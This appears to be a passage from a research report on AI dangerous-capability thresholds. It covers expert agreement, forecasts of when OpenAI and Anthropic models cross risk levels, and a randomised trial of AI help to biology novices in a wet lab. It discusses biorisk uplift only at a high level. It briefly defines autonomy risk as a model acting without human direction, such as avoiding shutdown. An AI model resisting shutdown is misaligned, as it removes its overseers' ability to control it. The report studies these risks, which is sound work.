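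These figures come from three psychiatrists rating single replies, so they don't predict how well a panel reading a model's test results would agree about a threshold. But judges of AI risk could differ in the same consistent way. Two experts might rank 20 models in the same order of danger. If one wants strong proof before declaring that a model has crossed the threshold and the other acts on a suspicion, they will still disagree about every model between their two lines. More test results wouldn't necessarily help, because the experts already agree on the ranking. Averaging their lines would produce one that neither expert holds. Jafari and colleagues argue that the same thing happens when developers average expert ratings to train a model.

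### Giving experts the same models to judge

None of these studies asked independent experts to place the same threshold, or to classify the same model from the same evidence. The principle with the most support in the OECD survey was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds. That depends on competent outsiders reaching the same verdict from the same evidence. Researchers could test whether they do without waiting for better evaluations.

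The researchers would start by preparing a dossier on each model, containing its test results, how hard the testers tried to bring out its abilities, and any measurements of uplift. They would remove the names of the model and its developer, the date, and the developer's own conclusion. Otherwise a judge could repeat that conclusion or mark down a developer they distrust. Some judges would still recognise a model from its scores, so the researchers should ask every judge to guess which model it was and separately analyse the judgements of those who guessed correctly.

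The dossiers should cover models on both sides of the line, because kappa means little if nearly all are harmless. A reasonable mix would be one third that developers easily cleared, one third that they classified as over the threshold, and one third that they found hard to call, including cases that led to a precautionary trigger. The researchers would use the developers' verdicts only to choose the models, not as the right answers. They should report results for the difficult third separately, since a high overall kappa could come entirely from the easy cases.

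Twenty models would be too few. If the two panels in the earlier example produced a kappa of 0.38, the 95% interval would run from roughly −0.04 to 0.79, a range from chance to good agreement. With 80 dossiers, it would narrow to about 0.17 to 0.58. There may not be 80 well-documented models close to any one threshold, but the researchers could make more dossiers by changing a single result in existing ones, such as the outcome of an uplift trial. This would also show which evidence affects the judges' decisions, although near-copies add less information than new models.

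No judge could read 80 dossiers carefully. The cybercrime experts each made about 50 estimates in each of two rounds, and Murray and colleagues say such exercises take weeks or months. If each panel had 20 judges and every judge read 20 dossiers, five judges on each panel would read each dossier, and their majority view would be the panel's verdict. A couple of dossiers could appear twice in slightly different form to check each judge's consistency, because someone who contradicts their own earlier verdict is unlikely to agree reliably with anyone else.

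For each model, judges would estimate the chance that it meets the threshold, give a verdict, and say whether they would adopt the safeguards that the threshold calls for. The safeguards need a separate question because judges who give opposite verdicts may still both want cheap safeguards. Judges would then rank their dossiers by danger and mark where they would start requiring the safeguards. This would show where each judge puts the line, and whether judges who disagree about the line still agree about the order.

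Half the judges should get the threshold as a company published it, and half should get a more precise version. For example, "meaningful" help to novices might become a doubling of the share of novices who complete a specified laboratory task. If kappa were 0.3 with the original wording and 0.7 with the precise one, most of the disagreement would have come from the original wording, which a company can fix quickly. If the precise wording made no difference, the disagreement would come from the evidence or the judges.

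Many pass marks were set without a second panel. The second panel should come from a different pool of people and have no contact with the first. Within each panel, judges would answer in private, discuss the cases, and answer again in private, as in the IDEA protocol. Only the first answers are independent enough to test agreement, but comparing them with the later ones would show whether discussion helps judges agree.

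Before seeing any data, supporters of each position should say which results would count against it. The cut-offs suggested here are conventions too, so both sides would also have to accept them in advance.

If expert panels had the precise wording and full evidence and their agreement still had a kappa below 0.4, that should worry people who want thresholds fixed now. A company could then find a qualified judge to support almost any verdict, so a threshold could hardly constrain it.

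If kappa stayed above 0.7 for the difficult dossiers, people who think the science is too immature would have to give up the claim that competent judges can't tell which models have crossed a line. They could still argue that the line has little to do with harm. The researchers could test that by withholding uplift trial results from some dossiers, then checking whether the trials had found substantial uplift in the models that judges said had crossed the line.

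People who think a line set by judgement is good enough can accept some disagreement about whether a model has crossed it. But their position requires a second panel to put the line in roughly the same place, and judges to agree about when to adopt cheap safeguards. If switching panels moved more than, say, one dossier in five to the other side of the line, the line would depend too much on who was on the panel. If judges could not agree even about cheap safeguards, the position would lose its strongest argument.

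Limited access to evidence could weaken the study, because developers publish only part of what they know about their models. The researchers could therefore prepare two versions of some dossiers, one from public documents and one with the developer's confidential results, and give them to different judges. If only the judges with the confidential results agreed, outsiders would need those results to verify that a model had crossed a threshold.

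## Did forecasters foresee when thresholds would be crossed?

Forecasting when a threshold will be crossed is a harder test of its wording than applying it to existing models. Forecasters have to decide in advance what would count as a crossing, and someone else has to decide later whether it happened. If they interpret the threshold differently, a company can't plan around it either.

Forecasts also show how much warning a company can expect before a threshold is crossed. A company that needs six months to build safeguards needs at least six months' notice, and a forecast that could be wrong by three years gives it almost none.

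Neither result shows whether the threshold is in the right place, since a crossing can be predictable without being dangerous.

### Four questions about OpenAI

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, the website AI Digest asked its followers to predict how AI would develop in 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents. Four questions concerned the first version of OpenAI's framework, which rated models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas of risk. Respondents gave the probability that, by the end of 2025, OpenAI would report a higher rating for a model as assessed before safeguards were applied.

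The research institute Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The table gives the median answers. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and autonomy means the ability to act without human direction, for example by avoiding shutdown.

| Area | Starting level | Level asked about | Median probability | Outcome | Squared error |
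|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| CBRN | Medium | High | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Autonomy | Low | Medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | Medium | High | 40% | Void | – |

The last column shows the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, counting a yes as 1. For cybersecurity, the gap is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which squares to 0.16. The average of these squares is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The forecasts for the three resolved questions score about 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%.

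Three questions are too few to show much, though. Even if the medians had been exactly the right probabilities and the questions independent, the expected score would have been 0.23, with a 40% chance of scoring worse than 0.25. The result also depends heavily on the CBRN question, as the score is 0.14 without it.

The respondents' median probability for the CBRN rating was only 30%, though they were not inclined to play down AI. Half of them expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes.

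The forecasters did better on test scores. They expected the best model to score 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and it scored 40.7%. On RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research skills, they expected 1.1 and the result was 1.13. Their biggest miss on a benchmark was Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, where they expected 62% and the best model reached 82%.

Epoch AI read the reasons some respondents gave for their forecasts. Many thought models would struggle to devise truly novel CBRN threats, and Epoch AI believes they were right. But a model could also reach High by giving people with basic training meaningfully better help in creating a threat, and respondents expected this to take longer than it did.

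Some respondents also expected OpenAI to avoid reporting higher risks. Someone who thought there was an 80% chance that a model would gain the ability, and a 50% chance that OpenAI would admit it if it did, would have answered 40%. A yes or no at the end of the year can't show which of the two probabilities was wrong.

Individual forecasters may have done better than the median. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, says she did fine on the risk levels. She overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark, so the survey doesn't show that informed people always underestimate progress.

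### Who decided the answers

Sources disagree about the starting levels. Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that o1-preview, the OpenAI model that set the baseline, had been rated Low on CBRN and Medium on cybersecurity. Epoch AI lists it as Medium on CBRN and Low on cybersecurity. Epoch AI's version fits the questions, which asked about "Medium or higher" for cybersecurity and "High or higher" for CBRN. If cybersecurity had already been at Medium, the answer to that question would have been yes before anyone made a forecast. The forecasting site Metaculus hosted copies of the questions, and its *OpenAI flags medium AI cybersecurity risk by 2025* has the same wording.

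The error may have appeared only in the later commentary. But if a respondent thought CBRN started at Low, they were forecasting a rise of two levels, which would make 30% a much bolder answer.

The outcomes depended on OpenAI's own reports. The company rated Deep Research, its tool for researching questions online, as Medium in cybersecurity, and its o3-mini model as Medium in autonomy. It gave both ratings before replacing the framework in April 2025. The new version dropped persuasion, which OpenAI said it would handle through other policies, such as restrictions on political campaigning. Researchers still measure how persuasive models are, but their findings can't settle a question about a rating that OpenAI no longer uses.

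Voiding a question can also distort the score. If companies tended to drop a category when a model was about to reach an awkward level in it, the remaining questions would be a biased sample of the originals. Nothing in the survey suggests that OpenAI dropped persuasion for this reason, but the forecasters' 40% estimate was not scored.

The new framework also replaced CBRN with a category for biological and chemical capability. Binksmith and colleagues said in May 2025 that they would therefore resolve the CBRN question as ambiguous, but Epoch AI later reported the answer as yes.

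The change is defensible because the new High level also concerns meaningful help to novices, so a model that reached it would probably have met the old definition too. But the question asked what OpenAI had reported, and Epoch AI says only that GPT-5.2 "seems to have met this bar". OpenAI had said it lacked definitive evidence that the earlier GPT-5 could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. A strict resolver might have voided the question or even answered no. A "no" would have improved the forecasters' score from 0.26 to 0.12.

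Forecasters elsewhere seem to have struggled with the same ambiguity. In July 2025, nine people put the probability at 40% on Metaculus' copy of the question, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024). *AI and Biological Risk*, a forecaster's blog post written after GPT-5 came out, quotes 65% for the same question. The probability on Metaculus later fell to 10%. OpenAI's models are unlikely to have become worse at biology in those months, so the fall may reflect doubts about how the question would resolve.

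Eli Lifland, one of the survey's designers, made the resolution decisions and chose the scoring method. He writes in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that he therefore stayed anonymous on the leaderboard. One of his colleagues came tenth out of 413. Nothing suggests that Lifland's role affected the results. The arrangement is reasonable for an informal contest, but it would not be strict enough for forecasts that a regulator meant to rely on.

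### A precautionary trigger that nobody could score

Anthropic adopted the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, which caused a different difficulty. *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, covered announcements made before the end of 2025 and required a clear statement "without hedging".

In May 2025 Anthropic turned on the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4, and the question's author prepared to resolve it as yes. Another user pointed out that Anthropic had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold, only that it couldn't rule this out. The author then held off on resolving the question. The blog post on biological risk still quoted a 37% chance of yes after GPT-5 came out in August.

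The safeguards were already running, which was the event that mattered for planning. Someone who had predicted that Anthropic would need them in 2025 was right, but the market could not reward that prediction.

Another market, *When will Anthropic first train an AI system*, would become void a year after Anthropic adopted any policy that prevented it from disclosing its classifications. But the market's main condition left the same gap, because it required Anthropic to have "found" that a model qualified.

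### The virologists' test

The clearest evidence that forecasters missed a crossing comes from a study that did not rely on the company's classification. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028, then said how the risk would change if AI gained certain abilities.

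One of these abilities was to match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory procedures. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent thought this would not happen until after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to compare AI models with virologists on the test. OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team by April 2025, more than five years earlier than the median forecast. The institute thinks models had probably also met another of its conditions, giving strong answers to long questions on biological threats.

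A regulator that relied on these forecasts and scheduled new safeguards for 2030 would have been far too late. However, a model can match a team of virologists on a test without crossing its developer's threshold. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, it said that neither reached its High level in biology, although they could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. One of these models had already matched the virologists. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's models reached High by the end of that year, so the experts' forecast was years late for both the test and the threshold.

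OpenAI itself gave better warning. In its report on Deep Research, released before o3, it said its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known threats, and would cross the threshold "in the near future". A developer should have an advantage over outsiders because it sees its unreleased models and test results. But nobody can score a forecast of "the near future", because any crossing within a year or two might fit it.

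The study's estimates of harm are more useful for judging what crossing a threshold would mean. The median expert put the risk of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. According to the blog post, the median superforecaster's estimate rose only from 0.38% to 0.7%. The experts' increase of 1.2 percentage points would mean at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

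The two expert figures also show that the experts didn't expect the ability to arrive soon. For their conditional estimates, they assumed that someone tested the models in early 2026. A person who held both median views could have given the models at most a 20% chance of passing, because a 20% chance of a 1.5% risk already accounts for the whole 0.3% overall risk, even if there were no risk without the ability. Such a person should have raised their estimate about fivefold on learning that o3 had passed. The medians come from a group, so they needn't fit together exactly, but most respondents who held views like these would have had to make a large correction.

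As with other rare disasters, nobody can check the harm estimates by counting cases. The accuracy of forecasts about when AI would pass a test doesn't show whether these estimates are right either.

A tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 supports treating short-term forecasts separately from estimates of long-term risk. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

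Results from the same tournament suggest that forecasters underestimated AI more generally. On four tests of AI ability, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and specialists gave 24.6%. Across all resolved questions, individual participants also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Extending the trend is therefore a harder baseline for threshold forecasts to beat than always saying 50%.

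The biology study gave one reason for optimism. If AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against attempts to get round their safeguards and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. If the experts are right, the response to a crossing matters far more than forecasting its exact date, provided the response is ready in time. A later laboratory trial directly tested whether models give novices that much help.

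### Forecasts of later crossings

In July 2025 Metaculus opened a series of questions about when OpenAI would report that a model had reached High or Critical. For cybersecurity, Metaculus' *Dates that OpenAI reports an AI reached these cybersecurity risk levels* (2025) shows estimates of 20 April 2026 for High and 23 April 2027 for Critical. OpenAI had classified GPT-5.5 as High by its release in April 2026, so the estimate for High was about right or too late. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical by 1 September 2026, nearly eight months before the estimated date.

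This result is of limited use because the page lists only one forecaster, as does Metaculus' companion question on biology and chemistry. That forecaster expected OpenAI to report High in April 2026, but Epoch AI's reading of the survey question implies that OpenAI had done so by the end of 2025.

The question on AI self-improvement attracted more forecasters. By October 2025, 42 people on Metaculus' *Dates that OpenAI reports an AI reached these self-improvement risk levels* (2025) had forecast High for April 2029 and Critical for October 2032. *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level* quotes OpenAI's definition of High, under which the model's effect must equal giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024. The first date will be hard to confirm because outsiders can't observe how much such an assistant would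 have helped OpenAI's researchers.

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 raise a similar difficulty, even though she uses a number. She gives a 10% chance that AI research will be almost fully automated by the end of the year, meaning that progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25% if the leading company dismissed all its technical staff. She calls the figure "pretty arbitrary", but the larger obstacle is that it can't be tested directly, because no company will dismiss its staff to do so.

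When a company rewrites a threshold, forecasts about the old one may never be tested. On Metaculus' *Dates that Anthropic reports an AI reached these AI R&D risk levels* (2025), two people expected level 4 in August 2027 and level 5 in February 2028. Level 4 meant full automation of an entry-level researcher's work. Anthropic replaced that threshold in February 2026 and no longer has a reason to report that an AI reached it, but the question can stay open until 2041. On Metaculus' *Date that Anthropic reports an AI reached CBRN level 4* (2025), three forecasters expected that crossing in October 2027, and Anthropic has since rewritten its threshold for novel weapons too.

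Some forecasts are also of little use, such as those from *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4*, a thinly traded Manifold market on Anthropic's next safety level. It gave a 50% chance that this would happen before the first half of 2028 and a 48% chance that it would happen before the second half. A later deadline can't be less likely to be met than an earlier one, so the two probabilities contradicted each other, and no trader had corrected them.

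Even a company's formal declaration may not settle whether a threshold has been crossed. *Anthropic ASL-4 determination by May 2027*, from the forecasting service FutureSearch, gives a 78% chance that by 21 May 2027 Anthropic will declare that a model has crossed one of its next thresholds or activate equivalent safeguards. According to FutureSearch, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic based this on expected progress and overall acceleration, without naming a model or relying on what its current models could do.

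FutureSearch does not count the filing as a yes, because the question requires a particular model or new safeguards. If its account is right, Anthropic has announced a crossing that does not count under the published forecast question. Much of the remaining uncertainty is about how Anthropic will present its decisions. FutureSearch says, for example, that Anthropic might describe new safeguards as mere policy updates, so the 78% is largely a forecast of what Anthropic will choose to say.

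Forecasts of test results are easier to check. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimates how long software tasks take a human expert, then finds the longest ones that models complete 80% of the time. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts expected this length to rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5 hours. Superforecasters also expected models to reach eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did, though they had been the more sceptical group in the 2022 tournament.

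METR published a result for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, near the end of the survey, so later respondents could know more than earlier ones. The same thing happened in the AI Digest survey when OpenAI announced o3. The median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% below the eventual score before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. An average over the whole survey can hide a change this large, so we need to know when a forecast of a threshold was made to judge how much warning it gave.

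### How to run a better test

A better study would quote the exact wording of each threshold and use that wording throughout, even if a company later rewrote the threshold. The researchers would also replace vague terms with precise ones, as in the agreement study, and add a rule for settling the question if nobody runs the trial that a definition calls for.

Each threshold needs three separate questions:

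- Will independent judges find that a model meets the frozen wording by a given date?
- Will the company say that a model has crossed the threshold?
- Will the company apply the safeguards, whether because of a crossing or as a precaution?

For Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the judges would have decided the first question, the answer to the second would have been no, and the answer to the third would have been yes. Separating the questions also shows how much forecasters trust a company. Someone who gives 80% to the first question and 40% to the second sees at least a 40% chance that the company will disagree with the judges or keep quiet.

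The judges should have no financial tie to the developers and no forecasts of their own in the contest. They could use the blind dossiers described for testing agreement between panels. If six of ten judges say a model has crossed the threshold, the researchers could score forecasts against 0.6 instead of forcing a yes. They should keep questions on which the judges repeatedly split evenly, because those splits would show that the wording is at fault.

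The study also needs far more questions. Suppose a forecaster always answers 70% or 30%, and the outcome they consider likelier happens 70% of the time. This forecaster has real skill, but their expected Brier score is 0.21, only 0.04 better than always answering 50%. Each question scores either 0.09 or 0.49, so the average over a short list depends mostly on luck. It would take about 84 independent questions before the expected advantage reached twice its standard error, a common minimum for ruling out luck.

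A study of five developers, each with two levels of threshold in four areas, would cover 40 thresholds. Asking about three deadlines for each would give 120 questions, but their outcomes would not be independent. A model that crosses a threshold in March has also crossed it by June, and a general advance in AI could push several companies past their thresholds in the same month. The study would therefore have to run for several years or include some of the narrower abilities that lead up to each threshold. Including several developers would at least keep most of the questions valid if one company rewrote its thresholds.

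Forecasters should update their answers every three months, so that the researchers can see how accurate they were two years, one year and three months ahead. The researchers would compare the forecasts with a simple extension of past trends, which beat individual forecasters in 2022. Each question would also need dozens of forecasters, paid if necessary, because volunteers had no reason to answer the series on OpenAI and few did.

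For some thresholds, the researchers should also ask forecasters when a slightly higher version would be crossed, such as tripling novices' success rate instead of doubling it. The gap between the two dates would show how much preparation time depends on where the threshold is set.

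## Did crossing a biological threshold mean the help to novices that was expected?

AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test years earlier than the median forecast, but companies define their biological thresholds by what people can do with a model's help. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in the Hindustan Times, recounts that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google added precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would give such help to people with little scientific training. The companies relied largely on tests of the models, which may not show what a beginner can do in a laboratory.

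### What the companies' tests measured

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed what eight AI companies had published about their biological tests. The most common kind was a set of questions that a computer can mark, which made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. On the public question sets, models mostly scored below human experts in early 2023, but by mid-2025 they were clearly ahead on most of them.

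A low score on such a test is good evidence that a model adds little danger, but a high score is hard to interpret. In one widely used test, the model has to find errors planted in published laboratory instructions, but an attacker could look up the correct version. Ho and Berg thought the virologists' test was the most informative, because it covers practical problems whose answers are hard to find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22% on questions in their own specialities.

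Companies published much less about their other tests. Anthropic measured how much Claude Opus 4 improved people's written plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and one of its warning signs was a fivefold improvement over the internet alone. People with only the internet scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would be 125%, which is possible only if the scale goes above 100%. Anthropic had not published the marking scheme. Four of the eight companies had released nothing to show whether they tested for biological risk.

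People who doubt that AI makes biological attacks much easier tend to give two reasons. Laboratory work depends on manual skill learned by doing, and an attacker also needs a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up unnoticed. The companies' tests barely addressed either point. Ho and Berg suspected that the doubters overrated manual skill, but thought it would take trials in a real laboratory to find out. They concluded that the tests made the danger plausible without giving strong evidence for it, and that plausibility was enough to justify Anthropic's precaution.

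### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind so far. Earlier public studies of laboratory work with AI either had at most ten participants or were short. This trial recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' practical experience of the techniques involved. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

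The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4 and, from August, GPT-5. The developers' safety classifiers, which might block some questions from the public, were off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group.

Participants received goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. They could try as often as they liked. The three core tasks, out of five, were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together model the route to building a virus from its genetic sequence. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

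*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the share of each group that succeeded. Hong and colleagues give more exact figures for the core tasks combined.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes accurately (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
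| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The researchers had chosen the measure in the last row in advance as their main outcome. Five people without AI and four with it completed the core tasks.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. The AI group grew its cells about six days sooner on average. When Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached each step, except the last one in assembling DNA. The difference in growing cells was close to statistical significance, and it was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. That comparison is less reliable because it leaves out people who dropped out, possibly for different reasons in the two groups.

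After the trial ended, the researchers also had to lower their own threshold, the amount of virus that counted as success, to match what their staff could produce with the quantities supplied. They did this before anyone analysing the data knew who had been in which group, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour either group.

### What nine successes can rule out

The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the other group, but the AI group would have had the higher rate if two more of its members had finished. The 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by about two and a half.

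The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than the researchers expected. They chose the group sizes expecting 18.8% of people to succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. At the actual success rates, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The trial is more informative about the difference in percentage points than about the ratio, because 2.6 times a small success rate is still small. Four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded, which gives a 95% interval for that group's success rate of about 2% to 13%. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 10 percentage points in favour of the internet alone to about 7 points in favour of AI.

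Whether the trial shows that the 2025 models stayed below the threshold depends on how large an improvement the threshold requires. The models fell short of a fivefold improvement on these tasks, but the trial can't show whether they reached a doubling. OpenAI's word "meaningful" could refer to either amount.

Righetti (2025), who later became one of the trial's senior authors, sets a numerical threshold for such help in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. A model crosses it if a randomised trial finds that the model enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and if experts also rate the attack plans it helps to write as satisfactory. He chose these conditions so that he could convert them into harm, which he did by estimating how many people have the skills, how many would try, how many the authorities would stop, and how often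 an attack would start an epidemic.

He estimates the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker at 0.15% without such a model and 1.0% with one, if nobody takes further precautions. The increase amounts to about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. Eleven experts and superforecasters reviewed his estimates, and their median figures were a little lower, at 0.1% and 0.6%. The ranges are very wide. His own estimate with such a model runs from 0.15% to 13%, and the low end equals his central estimate without one.

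A gain of 10 percentage points is just outside the range consistent with the trial's data. The participants resembled the people Righetti had in mind, and the harmless virus is generally easier to make than influenza. On that evidence, the models of mid-2025 had probably not met his first condition, but the trial did not examine the second. Participants also had only eight weeks, while someone determined to make a weapon could keep trying for a year.

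### Pooling the tasks

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks together. It includes a skill level for each person and a difficulty level for each task, and uses the results from each task to inform the estimates for the others. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 (the same upper limit as before, by coincidence). The estimated probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%.

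The figure of 1.42 is the best single estimate from the trial, but the researchers chose the method after they had seen the data. It is also an estimate for one task. For success at all three core tasks together, the statistical model gives an estimate of only 1.32, not the almost threefold increase you would get by multiplying 1.42 across the three tasks.

The main reason is that the same people tended to succeed at every task. In the group without AI, 18% assembled the DNA and 12% produced the virus, which they could attempt only after growing the cells. If these successes had been independent, about 2% of the group would have completed all the core tasks, but 6.6% did. Risk models that multiply the chances of getting through each stage of an attack, as the cyber and biology calculations described earlier do, can be badly wrong if they use averages for the whole population at every stage.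 The risk depends on how many people are good enough at all of the stages, and on whether AI increases that number.

### What forecasters expected

Before the result was known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) gives their median forecasts for the share of each study group that would complete the core tasks.

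| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. If AI had given novices a 27% chance of success, the probability of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been less than one in a million, so the trial's small size can't explain the gap between that forecast and the result.

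The virologists were furthest from the result, mostly because they overestimated what beginners can do unaided. They expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, whereas the superforecasters expected it to double. The differences between the groups are uncertain, since there were only 17 virologists and none of the gaps was statistically significant. However, the groups stayed in the same order in more than three quarters of the samples the institute simulated from the data.

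Experts had thus underestimated AI's progress on the virologists' test and overestimated its practical help, although many people had assumed that better scores would mean more help. Anyone who judged practical help by the test score would have concluded in April 2025 that novices were already getting a great deal of it.

The institute also asked the forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%, but a quarter of them said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

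The new panel's median matched the experts' figure in the institute's earlier study, even though those experts had expected the risk to rise fivefold if AI matched the top virologists, which had since happened. The two panels had different members, and the new one included more superforecasters, who had expected a smaller rise. Some members may also have given the test less weight after seeing that nothing dramatic followed.

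Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the trial's result. The median risk estimate fell to 0.2%, with 26 forecasters lowering their estimates, 30 keeping them the same and nine raising them. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. A modest revision is reasonable because the estimate also covers laboratory accidents and attacks by experts, and it was for 2028 rather than 2025.

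The forecasters' estimates also moved much closer together. Parry and colleagues take this as a sign that the new information built consensus. But by then the forecasters had also seen one another's estimates, so the trial may not be the only cause. A third survey would separate the two effects if half the forecasters saw only the trial results and half saw only the other forecasts.

The forecasters did treat the trial as relevant to danger. Their median estimate of the annual risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without. It rose to 1.3% if half of the AI group succeeded. They therefore thought a fivefold gain in the laboratory would roughly double the risk, which means about 400 more expected deaths a year, counting only the minimum of 100,000 deaths. Righetti's estimate is much higher, mainly because he counts the full size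 of the epidemics he models, which could kill millions.

### Why high scores brought so little help

One explanation is that novices don't get the full benefit of a model's abilities. Hindustan Times reports a Scale AI study in which novices using AI scored 28% on the virologists' test, above the experts' average of 22%. But the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. Apparently, the novices either could not get the models' best answers or did not trust them.

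*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on computer-based problems and reported that AI users were 4.16 times more accurate. That figure appears to be an odds ratio, since the share of correct answers rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or 3.4 times as many. On one coding task, the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.78. The exception was a long-form virology test, on which people with AI scored 0.53 and people without it scored 0.58, a difference that was not statistically significant.

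In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose the problem. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. But those who used AI most were not clearly better at growing cells, so poor use of the models probably does not fully explain the trial's result.

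The models also gave bad advice. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A beginner would struggle to notice this. An expert can discard a wrong suggestion and use the rest, so tests written by experts may exaggerate what a novice will gain.

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* shows how much this mattered in the DNA task. For the study, published in November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans's team from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND examined participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. The task begins with a planning stage that needs only a computer. Participants had to choose the right components from a larger set and pick a suitable method.

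The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 AI users who reached this stage as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them succeeded, a rate of 21%, which seemed to show that beginners lacked the manual skill. But many had asked for several components at once, including wrong ones. By their last attempt, 27 of the 60 were using the wrong components and another four had the wrong method. Of the 29 who could have succeeded, 12 did, so the success rate in the practical stage was as high as 41%.

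If all 60 had planned correctly and then succeeded at that rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% in the group without AI. The real number would probably have been lower, because the people who planned well were probably also more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell whether those who planned badly would have failed anyway.

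### Newer models and other users

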